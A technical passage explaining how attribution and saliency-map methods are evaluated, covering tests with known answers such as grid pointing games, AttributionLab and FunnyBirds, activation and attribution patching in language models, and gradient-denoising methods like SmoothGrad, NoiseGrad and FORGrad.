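If someone can alter an image in a way that changes the map but not the output, they might hide a classifier's reliance on a watermark from an auditor who checks only the map. The map could mislead the auditor even though the gradient was mathematically correct for the altered image.

None of this makes low Max-Sensitivity evidence of faithfulness. A map that gives every pixel the same score for every image is perfectly stable, and an edge detector is close to it. Weight randomisation catches both, since neither depends on the network. Fresh noise has the opposite profile, as it passes weight randomisation and Random Logit but is very unstable. It is tempting to conclude that a method which does well on all three tests must be sound, but the seeded noise from earlier needs only one small addition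 to get through. If the program uses the class as well as the weights for its seed, and ignores the image, its results are:

| Map | Change when weights are random | Change between classes | Max-Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every pixel | None | None | 0 |
| Edge detector | None | None | Low |
| Fresh noise every time | Complete | Complete | High |
| Noise seeded by weights and class | Complete | Complete | 0 |

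The last map gets the best possible result in every column, even though it would be the same for any image.

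## Tests where the right answer is known

The noise map seeded by weights and class does perfectly on every test in the last section, but it would fail a comparison with a correct map. Photographs and trained networks don't come with correct maps. Some researchers therefore assume that the evidence must lie on the object. Others build the picture, or the whole network, so that they know where the evidence is. In language models, researchers swap one internal signal for another and measure the effect. Each approach loses some realism or answers a narrower question than whether a map is right.

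### Using location as the answer

The pointing game takes the highest-scoring pixel of a map and counts a hit if that pixel lies on the object. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this test "extremely loose" because one pixel decides the result. A map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel is on a dog, even if all its other high-scoring pixels are scattered over the garden. If the dog fills 60% of the picture, a random map scores a hit about 60% of the time.

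Tjoa and Guan drew artificial pictures of cells in ten classes, along with a correct heatmap for each picture. The heatmap gives 0.9 to the features that distinguish the class, such as a bar across the cell, 0.4 to the rest of the cell, and 0 to the background. They admit that these values rest on human judgement. For example, a plain cell differs from a barred one partly because it has no bar, but there is no pixel to mark for a missing bar.

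Every test that uses the outline of an object also penalises faithful maps of networks that rely on the background, such as the classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow. Relying on the background can be sensible, because a blurred grey shape on water is more likely to be a boat than a car.

#### Grids of photographs

One remedy is to replace the surroundings with other photographs. In the grid pointing game, the tester puts four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid, asks for a map of one class, and computes

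score = positive attribution inside that class's tile / positive attribution in the whole grid

A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores 0.25, and a perfect map scores 1. The whole tile counts as correct, so a map can mark the water around a boat without penalty.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, ran this test with eleven methods on two ImageNet classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18. They used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. Grad-CAM did well. Pure gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did poorly at the pixel level, where their positive scores hardly followed the layout of the grid.

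Grad-CAM did better partly because its task was easier. It usually explains only the computation from the final convolutional layer to the logit, while a pixel gradient covers every layer. When Rao and colleagues applied gradient times input and Integrated Gradients to that final layer, both performed nearly as well as Grad-CAM.

The formula also works poorly for pure gradients. A positive derivative means that brightening a pixel raises the score, but the pixel isn't necessarily evidence for the class. If the network recognises a black dog by its dark fur, the derivatives on the dog may be mostly negative, and the test discards them.

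Noise is another likely reason for the low scores. Rao and colleagues blurred the Integrated Gradients maps, replacing each pixel's score with a weighted average over its neighbourhood. With a wide enough blur on VGG11, these maps outperformed Grad-CAM's, which suggests that the unblurred scores favoured the right tile but varied too much from pixel to pixel for the test to detect this. Blurring also helped gradient times input on VGG11, but not on ResNet-18. The researchers suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a step that recentres the signals between layers around zero and so changes some of their signs. When they added it to VGG11, blurring stopped helping there too.

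Grids don't fully solve the problem of context, because the network still processes all four tiles together. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the lower right dog affected the logit for the upper left dog's breed, since the breeds share simple features. A map that marks both dogs may be faithful but still lose points.

#### Cutting the connections

Rao and colleagues therefore built a version called DiFull, in which each tile has its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into logits, with no connections from the other tiles. Attribution outside the tile is certainly wrong, because those pixels cannot affect the logit. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, to detect methods that mark anything resembling the class.

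| Method, at its usual layer | Ordinary grid | DiFull |
|---|---|---|
| Pure gradient | Poor | Near-perfect |
| Integrated Gradients | Poor | Near-perfect |
| Guided Backpropagation | Poor | Near-perfect |
| Grad-CAM | Good | Worse, marks both tiles of the class |
| RISE | Poor | Poor |

If a pixel has no connection to a logit, the derivative is exactly zero, so the pure gradient can't fail this test. Grad-CAM averages its gradients over the whole picture before it weights the feature maps, so it highlights the second photograph of the class even though the logit doesn't depend on it. RISE covers the picture with random masks and credits every pixel that stays visible when the score is high, including pixels in the wrong tile.

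A near-perfect score on DiFull is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is right. Guided Backpropagation also gets one, even though its maps barely depend on the network's last layer. The test detects attribution to pixels that cannot affect the output, but, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it provides no ground truth for which pixels matter within a tile.

#### Focus

*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, 2021) uses a mosaic of four photographs, two of the target class and two of other classes. Its score, Focus, is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target tiles. If a map for "cat" puts 75 units of positive attribution on the cat tiles and 25 on the others, its Focus is 0.75. An uninformative map should get 0.5.

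Every tile is an ordinary photograph, so only the borders between tiles are out of distribution, which is an advantage over deletion tests. The layout still has some effect on the scores. With Grad-CAM on a cats-and-dogs classifier, they tended to be higher when the two cats were next to each other.

Arias-Duart and colleagues compared six methods in 2021 and found Grad-CAM and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation consistently reliable. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients produced much the same explanation regardless of the class being explained. The comparison did not include the pure gradient, and SmoothGrad is the closest substitute among the six.

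The good result for Relevance Propagation seems to conflict with Sixt and colleagues' proof. The version in this experiment used the z⁺ rule, which loses information about the class, in nearly all the convolutional layers, but the fully connected layers above them used a rule that keeps signs. Those upper layers may be enough to send the relevance to the right tile. Since convolutions connect only nearby pixels, the relevance then stays in roughly the same place as it moves down to the input. If so, a map can get a high Focus even if the pattern inside each tile contains no information about the class.

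Attribution can also fall on the wrong tile because the network has learned to associate cats with something in a photograph of a dog. Arias-Duart and colleagues use such cases to look for biases in a classifier. That is reasonable once there is other evidence that the attribution method works, but the same misplaced attribution can't be treated as both an error in the method and a finding about the network.

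*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) extends Focus to negative scores, which should fall on the tiles of the other classes. Testers can then compute standard classifier measures, such as the F1 score, but only for methods that produce negative scores.

### Building the answer in

With artificial data, a researcher can decide which features determine the label, but a network can reach perfect accuracy without using all of them. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on two pictures. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the other had a disc in the centre and another disc near the lower right edge. The network classified both pictures correctly. It was still always right when shown only the shapes near the edge, but did no better than guessing when shown only the central shapes. If both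 shapes had been treated as the right answer, an attribution map that correctly showed the network's reliance on the edge shapes alone would have been scored as wrong.

A training set of two pictures is an extreme case, but larger datasets can also contain several clues that are each enough to predict the label, and the labels alone don't determine which one a network uses.

#### A network with hand-set weights

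Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network finds the most common colour in a picture. It recognises each colour with three small circuits, one each for the red, green and blue values. Each circuit detects one whole number. The circuit for 5, for example, outputs 1 when its input is 5 and 0 for every other whole number. The layers above then count the pixels of each colour.

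Each picture contains four coloured patches on a dark grey background. In the answer key, pixels of the winning colour get 1, pixels of the other three colours get −1 because they compete with the winner, and the background gets 0. A map passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5. F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall is the average attribution on those pixels after the map is scaled to a maximum of 1.

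Because of the scaling, a map can locate the relevant pixels correctly and still get a low F1. Suppose 100 pixels are relevant, and a map gives one of them a score of 1, each of the other 99 a score of 0.1, and the background 0. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is only 0.109, so its F1 is about 0.2.

The 2023 results depended heavily on the settings:

- Integrated Gradients passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), as its baseline, but failed with black, (0, 0, 0). The two are hard to tell apart by eye.
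- LIME, which first divides the picture into regions, passed with two of the three programs for dividing it and failed with the other.
- DeepSHAP, a variant of DeepLIFT, passed when signs were ignored and failed when they counted, because it often confused evidence for the winning colour with evidence against it.
- Grad-CAM passed on positive evidence only. Its maps covered the right pixels but were blurry.

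The comparison did not include pure gradients, but their score can be worked out for the circuit that detects 5. Its output rises in a straight line from 0 at 4 to 1 at 5, and falls back the same way to 0 at 6. The relevant pixels sit exactly at this peak, where no derivative exists. Common software treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as 0, so it reports a derivative of 1 there. A gradient map of the count would therefore mark exactly the right pixels, but it would imply that a slightly higher colour value raises the count, when in fact it lowers it. The gradient usually gets sensitivity right and fails to match the answer key, and it would do the reverse here only because of the software's convention.

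Such peaks are unlikely to be common in trained networks, so Zhang and colleagues present their test as a minimum requirement. A method that fails the test doesn't work for all networks, but a method that passes may still not work for a trained one.

#### Checking the removal tests against the answer

Researchers can also use a known answer to check other metrics. Zhang and colleagues made one network that responded unpredictably to colours it wasn't designed for, as a trained network might, and another that ignored them. They ranked eight methods by F1 and by each removal test, then computed the rank correlation between the F1 ranking and each of the others.

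| Response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

This supports the objection that removal tests partly measure how a network reacts to strange inputs. With an unpredictable network, the insertion test's ranking of the methods was unrelated to the correct one. The size of the effect is uncertain because eight methods are few for a rank correlation. The two rows also seem to use different answer keys, one with only the positive evidence and one with all of it.

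#### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (2023) uses a trained network but controls the pictures. The dataset has 50,500 computer-drawn birds of 50 invented species, which differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. The program can redraw any bird without its beak and fill in the background behind it. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is nothing new to the network. The importance of part j is the drop in the class score f when it is removed:

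gⱼ = f(bird) − f(bird without part j)

Unlike the answer in the location tests, this answer comes from the network itself, so it stays valid even if the network relies on the wrong parts. But it only measures the effect of removing one part at a time. Suppose a network gives a species a score of 1 if the image shows either a red beak or a striped tail. For a bird with both, removing either one alone doesn't change the score, so both parts get an importance of zero even though the network needs at least one of them.

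Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) used this benchmark in *ConEx* to compare their method with five others on a ResNet-50. Completeness measures whether a map covers all the important parts, correctness whether it covers only those, and contrastivity whether it distinguishes between classes. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
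| RISE | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| ConEx | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

ConEx builds its maps from visual concepts, and for this test its concepts were the same five parts that the benchmark scores. The other methods didn't have this advantage, which may explain some or all of ConEx's lead. The comparison didn't include pure gradients.

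#### Pure gradients against a computed answer

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, did include pure gradients. Their framework extends the removal of bird parts to silhouettes, tables and time series. They call the general approach SAIG, for "synthetic artificial intelligence ground truth".

The silhouettes are white birds on black, and removing a part turns its pixels black. Without colour, some species look identical, so 47 distinct species remain. For the time series, the program follows the bird's outline and records each point's distance from the centre, so a missing wing changes one stretch of the series. The tables have three numerical features with a hundred steps each, and the intervention lowers one feature by one step.

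The main score is similarity. It treats the map and the answer as shares of a total and adds up their overlap:

similarity = Σⱼ min(eⱼ, gⱼ)

where eⱼ is the map's share for feature j and gⱼ is the correct share. Identical lists get 1. For silhouettes, the table also includes AUC, which measures how well the map separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 for a random map.

| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Tables, similarity |
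|---|---|---|---|
| Pure gradient (absolute value) | 0.378 | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | not tested |
| LORE | not tested | not tested | 0.784 |

On silhouettes, the pure gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT tie for first on similarity and last on AUC. LIME comes last on similarity and first on AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute its high AUC to the program that divides the picture into regions, which separates the bird from the background before LIME assigns any scores. If they are right, the high AUC doesn't show that LIME found the part of the picture that mattered to the network.

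The average similarity is also unrepresentative of most pictures. The gradient's scores average 0.378 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their standard deviation of 0.427 is close to the largest possible for that average. Most pictures must therefore have scored near 0 or 1.

On tables, the gradient's 0.980 looks like a clear win, but the definition of the answer nearly guarantees it. Lowering a feature by one hundredth of its range and recording the change in output is a standard way of estimating a derivative. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained their network on labels based on a sum of sine curves:

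f(x) = 0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2)

Take this sum itself as the model, at the input (0.9, 0.5, 0.1):

| | Share for x₁ | Share for x₂ | Share for x₃ | Similarity to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer (one step down) | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.32 | |
| Pure gradient | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline zero | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Both methods are correct, but they measure different things. Integrated Gradients measures how much each feature contributes to the output compared with zero, and the first feature contributes most of it. The gradient measures sensitivity to small changes, which is low for the first feature because its curve is almost flat at 0.9. If the intervention had set each feature to zero, Integrated Gradients would have scored 1 and the gradient 0.49. The result on tables confirms that gradients measure sensitivity,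 which was already known, but it doesn't show that Integrated Gradients is a worse explanation.

For the time series, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues ran only methods that treat the model as a black box. Of these, RISE had the highest similarity (0.522) and KernelSHAP the lowest (0.007).

### Swapping activations inside a language model

Researchers who study language models often want to know which internal component produced an answer. A language model predicts the next word of a text. Its components include attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each word. All components read from and add to a running total called the residual stream. Each component's output is a list of numbers called its activation.

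Take the prompt "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to". A good model continues with "Anna". Researchers measure its preference as L, the logit for "Anna" minus the logit for "Tom". To find out whether a component contributes, they run the model on a second prompt with the names swapped and save that component's activation. Then they run the original prompt again, with the saved activation a′ in place of the original activation a. This is activation patching:

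effect = L(original prompt with a′) − L(original prompt)

A large drop in L means that the component carried information the model used to choose between the names. The experiment measures this effect directly, so nobody has to guess what a correct heatmap looks like. But it takes one run of the model for every component, and even GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, has 144 attention heads.

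Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one backward pass, which gives the gradient of L for every component at once:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input with the other prompt as the baseline, and it has the same weakness. On the saturating function from earlier, f(a) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a), it predicts no change when a goes from 2 to 0, although f drops by 1. When a goes from 0 to 2, it predicts a rise of 2 instead of 1.

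Here, one more run gives the right answer for any component, so the quality of a gradient approximation can be measured on a real, trained network.

#### Where the approximation fails

*AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching misses components that matter.

The first occurs in attention heads. A head uses a softmax to decide how much to attend to each word. If one of two words scores 10 points higher than the other, the softmax gives it a weight of 0.99995, and the slope at that point is about 0.00005. If patching reverses the two scores, the weight drops from almost 1 to almost 0, but the gradient predicts a drop of about 0.001. The proposed fix is to recompute the softmax with the patched values and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

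In the other situation, a component's effects partly cancel. The component might raise L by 5 directly and lower it by 3 through a later layer, for a true effect of 2. If the gradient overestimates the decrease as 5, the estimated total is zero and the component looks irrelevant. Randomly switching off some paths in the backward pass, and repeating this several times, makes exact cancellation less likely.

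Even so, in the 2024 study, attribution patching found important components significantly better than the other methods tested, and these two fixes improved it further. The study also proposes patching random groups of low-scoring components to put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

#### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. RelP's changed backward rules treat parts of the network as constants, including the attention weights and the factor by which a layer rescales its signals.

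One of these rules concerns the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that GPT-2 uses in its MLPs. It multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The gradient takes into account that Φ(z) also changes with z, whereas RelP holds it constant. For a unit at z = −1:

| Patched value | True change in output | Gradient estimate | RelP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
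| 0 | +0.159 | −0.083 | +0.159 |
| 1 | +1.000 | −0.167 | +0.317 |

The GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so its slope at −1 has the wrong sign for any large step upwards. RelP instead uses the ratio of output to input, which is the average slope between zero and z. This gives the right sign in both rows and the right size when the patched value is zero.

In 2025, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues computed activation patching for 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Tom and Anna, and measured how closely attribution patching and RelP correlated with it. They tested eight models, from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Qwen2 with 7 billion. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. They chose to highlight this example, so the usual gap is probably smaller, but RelP did consistently better across the models, with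 the largest differences for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

A correlation of 0.006 means that the gradient's estimates were useless for comparing those components. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the favourable 2024 result, because a method can find a few very important components and still be poor at estimating the effects of all of them. The earlier problems also concerned attention, where RelP's advantage was smaller. Correlation ignores scale, so RelP's estimates could all be three times too large and still correlate perfectly. RelP needs no more computation than attribution patching, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

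*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes estimating every attention head's effect by attribution patching, flagging unreliable estimates with a separate score, and adding a second-order term to only the flagged estimates. This term accounts for how the slope changes as the activation moves to its patched value. If a is patched from 1 to 3 in L = a², the gradient predicts a rise of 4 and the second-order term adds another 4, giving the exact answer of 8. The correction can't help where the function is completely flat, as in the saturating example at a = 2, because the slope there isn't changing either.

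#### What a match with activation patching means

A high correlation shows that an approximation predicts what would happen if researchers swapped the activations. The prediction is about removing an activation and replacing it with one from a second prompt, and a different second prompt could give different effects. The swap also mixes two runs in a way that might never occur in normal use, which is an internal version of the out-of-distribution problem.

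A high score doesn't show what a component does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list three templates for their prompts, and in all of them the person who gives the object is named first. If the second prompt swaps the names throughout, the correct answer is still the second name. One component might identify the name that isn't repeated, while another copies the second name in the prompt. Patching either would change the answer from "Anna" to "Tom", so even a perfect approximation of patching would give both a high score.

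Neither number supports labeling the component "finds the person who receives the object". To test that label, a researcher would need prompts where the two explanations predict different answers, such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the second name is now the wrong answer.

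## Methods that remove noise from gradients

When Rao and colleagues blurred Integrated Gradients maps for their grids of photographs, the maps followed the grid better, as though noise had obscured a signal. "Noise" here describes how a map looks, with bright and dark pixels scattered in no pattern that a person can see. The backward pass involves no chance, so running it twice on the same network and photograph gives the same map.

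In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) consider two explanations for the scattered pixels in a gradient map. The pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is faithful and removing them would make it less accurate. Or the derivatives may fluctuate with changes to the image that are too small to matter, so their values at one exact photograph are a poor guide to how the network responds to it.

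Neither looking at a map nor measuring its smoothness can show whether its scatter is noise. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) measures smoothness by averaging the differences between neighbouring pixels' scores. A map that gives every pixel the same score gets a perfect zero on this measure but explains nothing. A more useful test is whether the scatter helps predict how the output changes when the input does, and the result can depend on the size and kind of input change.

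### Derivatives that change over tiny distances

Smilkov and colleagues added slight noise to a photograph in small steps, ending with a copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified the image correctly at every step, but the derivatives with respect to one pixel changed greatly. This is only an illustration from one pixel in one photograph, but training a network to produce correct outputs does not require its derivatives to vary smoothly.

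The gradient of a ReLU network also jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and is constant in each region of image space between these jumps. Goh and colleagues explain that in deep networks the gradient can change so sharply across inputs that it resembles white noise, an effect called gradient shattering.

SmoothGrad averages over these jumps. It adds random noise to every pixel, computes the gradient, repeats this with fresh noise, and takes the mean:

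SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

The noise has to be large enough to move the copies into other zones, since otherwise all n gradients being averaged are the same. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the difference between the image's highest and lowest values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They reported no measured gain, but they inspected 200 randomly chosen photographs and found the maps more coherent than those of the pure gradient or Integrated Gradients. This averaging didn't help when Hooker and colleagues later ran their retraining test.

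#### Noise in the weights

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) suggest a different reason why SmoothGrad produces clearer maps. It may do so partly because it collects strong gradients from near the decision boundary, where the network changes its answer. They found that the recommended noise is large enough to push images across this boundary and significantly reduce accuracy.

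Their method, NoiseGrad, leaves the image alone and disturbs the network. It multiplies each weight by its own random factor close to 1, computes the gradient, and averages over M disturbed networks:

NoiseGrad(x) = (1/M) · Σⱼ ∇S(x; W·ηⱼ), with the factors in ηⱼ drawn from N(1, σ²)

To choose σ, the user raises it until the network has lost about 5% of its advantage over guessing. A ten-class network with 90% accuracy is 80 points better than guessing, so its accuracy should fall to 86%. FusionGrad uses both kinds of noise, each at half strength:

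FusionGrad(x) = (1/NM) · Σⱼ Σₖ ∇S(x + εₖ; W·ηⱼ)

Ten samples of each kind were enough in practice. In 2021, Bykov and colleagues tested the methods on 256 pictures of handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs. The backgrounds contained no information about the digit, so the evidence should have been on or near the digit.

| Method | Location (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) |
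|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

The large gains were in location and stability. The gain in stability is expected, because an average over many maps varies less than a single map. Faithfulness correlation, the only column that measures the effect of removing pixels, rose by just 0.03, while its standard deviation across pictures was about 0.15. The denoised maps were also less sparse, with scores spread over more pixels.

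### Weak signals that pass through ReLUs

In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU passes the signal back unchanged whenever its unit is active, however weakly. Suppose one unit responds to a dog's ear with an activity of 10, and another responds to a patch of grass with an activity of 0.1. If both receive a backward signal of 1, both pass on 1, so the grass can look as bright as the ear even though its unit contributes a hundredth as much to the logit. A 2019 hypothesis is that maps are noisy because irrelevant features get through in this way.

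The corresponding remedy, Rectified Gradient, applies a threshold at every layer. For a unit with activity a and backward signal R, it works as follows:

pass on R if a·R > τ, and otherwise pass on 0

The user sets τ as a percentile of the products a·R in each layer, so that only the largest get through. Here the products are 10 and 0.1, and a threshold of 1 blocks the grass. The method's inventors reported that it outperformed other attribution methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

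The thresholded map no longer measures sensitivity exactly, because thresholding also blocks real signal. Brightening the grass does change the logit at the rate the gradient gives.

Rectified Gradient's maps may also not depend on the whole network. An active unit has a positive activation, so a threshold of zero on the activation times the signal blocks every negative signal and passes every positive one. Guided Backpropagation follows the same rule, and its maps hardly change when the last layer is randomised. A higher threshold still blocks all the negative signals, along with some of the positive ones. Randomising the last layer and checking whether the map changes would test whether Rectified Gradient has the same problem.

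### High frequencies from pooling and striding

Any picture is a sum of broad patterns, called low frequencies, and fine ones, called high frequencies. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) found that gradient-based maps contain more fine patterns than maps from methods such as RISE, which observe only the network's outputs. The paper attributes much of the difference to max-pooling, which shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

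If a block has the values 5, 4.9, 3 and 1, max-pooling keeps the 5, and the backward pass sends the whole signal to that position and none to the other three. Repeating this across the image produces a checkerboard. Average-pooling would send each position a quarter of the signal. Striding, in which a filter moves several pixels at a time, can cause similar patterns because some pixels feed into more units than others.

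The evidence for this cause is direct. In a ResNet50, the share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. It also jumped in an untrained network, so training didn't cause the jumps. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the gradients clearly had less high-frequency content.

The zeros in the gradient's checkerboard pattern are correct derivatives, although some papers call the pattern an artefact. If the two largest inputs to a max-pooling window are 5 and 4.9, the derivative of the maximum with respect to the 4.9 is zero. Raising the 4.9 by 0.05 leaves the maximum at 5, as this derivative predicts. Raising it by 0.3 increases the maximum to 5.2, which the derivative does not predict.

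#### FORGrad

Their remedy, FORGrad, computes the gradient, splits it into frequencies with a Fourier transform F, sets everything above a cut-off c to zero, and transforms the rest back:

∇_c S(x) = F⁻¹( F(∇S(x)), keeping only frequencies up to c )

The best cut-off differs between networks and attribution methods. For each combination, FORGrad tries a range of cut-offs on 1,280 photographs and keeps the one with the highest average of

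insertion area − deletion area

In one example with gradient times input, the best cut-off was 10 on a scale where 224 means no filtering, so the filter removed nearly all the fine detail. Muzellec and colleagues then scored the methods on 1,280 other photographs:

| Method, on ResNet50 | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Pure gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
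| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| RISE | 0.41 | not applicable |

The filter costs almost nothing. Filtered gradients for 100 photographs took 0.89 seconds, compared with 626 seconds for RISE.

However, the table reports the same score that the cut-off was chosen to maximise. Using new photographs rules out a cut-off that suits only the first set, but it can't correct a bias in the score itself. Insertion tends to give spread-out maps higher scores. On a correlation measure close to Bhatt and colleagues' faithfulness correlation, the pure gradient's score went from 0.40 to 0.39 after filtering. Muzellec and colleagues dismiss this result because random maps with more high frequencies also score better on that measure. They may be right, but then insertion and deletion should also be checked for a bias towards low frequencies.

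Results on the other checks were mixed. Filtering made the pure gradient more stable but Integrated Gradients slightly less stable. Methods that had failed the weight randomisation test still failed it. The improvement was smaller on a vision transformer, where the noise may have a different cause.

#### What the filter throws away

Suppose a logit is a linear function of four pixels in a row, with gradient (3, 1, 3, 1). The gradient is the sum of a broad pattern, (2, 2, 2, 2), and a fine one, (1, −1, 1, −1). A low-pass filter keeps only the broad pattern.

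| Change to the pixels | True change in the logit | Predicted by the full gradient | Predicted by the filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The filtered gradient accurately captures the effect of broad changes to the input but misses the effect of fine ones. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtered gradients predicted the outputs for slightly altered photographs almost as well as unfiltered ones, and concluded that the high frequencies carry no information. The example suggests the narrower conclusion that those frequencies mattered little for the alterations they tried.

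### Differences between separately trained networks

Two networks with the same design and the same training data can give different maps, because training starts from random weights and shows the images in random order. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured this in 2023. They trained 30 networks of each design and computed the mean and standard deviation of every pixel's score across the 30 maps. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

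SNR = ‖map of the means‖ / ‖map of the standard deviations‖

For pure gradients on three network designs and two collections of photographs, the ratio was between 0.44 and 0.59, so the differences between networks were larger than what they had in common. Accuracy couldn't have shown which map to trust, since all 30 networks in one group scored between 87.4% and 89.1%. For a photograph of a golf ball, the area one network highlighted hardly overlapped with the average map, although the researchers had chosen the networks they showed because they varied.

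The ratio was lower in deeper networks and higher in wider ones, and adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it a lot. Smoothing over noisy copies of the image didn't solve the problem. SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients still had ratios between 0.47 and 0.88.

The remedy is to train n networks and average their gradients:

average map = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇Sₖ(x), where Sₖ is the logit of network k

Random differences shrink with the square root of n, so 30 networks should improve the ratio about 5.5-fold and 50 networks about 7-fold.

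Whether the differences count as noise depends on what the user wants to explain. Woerl and colleagues have in mind a researcher who trains a classifier on tissue samples to learn which features predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. This researcher isn't interested in any particular network, so averaging over networks makes sense. An auditor checking whether one deployed classifier relies on a watermark needs an explanation of that classifier. If it uses the watermark and the other 29 ignore it, averaging over all 30 divides the watermark's scores by 30.

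Some of the variation may also come from the choice of output score. Woerl and colleagues used logits, and Srinivas and Fleuret showed that networks with identical probabilities can have different logit gradients. Repeating the measurement with the difference between two logits would show how much of the variation disappears.

### Using a cleaned gradient inside other methods

Many attribution methods use the gradient as an ingredient, so a denoised gradient can take its place. If D(x) is the denoised gradient, gradient times input becomes xᵢ · Dᵢ(x), and Integrated Gradients becomes

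(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ Dᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Computation time depends on D. With SmoothGrad at 50 copies and a path of 50 steps, one map takes 2,500 backward passes. A frequency filter adds almost no time, and using filtered gradients in this way raised the Integrated Gradients result in the FORGrad table from 0.24 to 0.31. Muzellec and colleagues also tried filtering the finished maps, which helped less, probably because a finished map has already been multiplied by the image, so the filter also blurs detail from the photograph.

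The substitution can break completeness. In the four-pixel example, the logit rises by 6 between a black baseline and the image (1, 0, 1, 0), but the scores from the filtered gradient are (2, 0, 2, 0), which add up to 4. With SmoothGrad, the scores add up to the change in the noise-averaged logit, which may differ from the change in the logit itself.

#### SmoothTaylor

Goh and colleagues go further and remove the baseline and the path. SmoothTaylor compares the image with R noisy copies of itself, z = x + ε:

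SmoothTaylorᵢ(x) = (1/R) · Σᵣ (xᵢ − zᵢ⁽ʳ⁾) · ∂S(z⁽ʳ⁾)/∂xᵢ

Each term estimates how much pixel i contributes to the difference between the clean image and one noisy copy.

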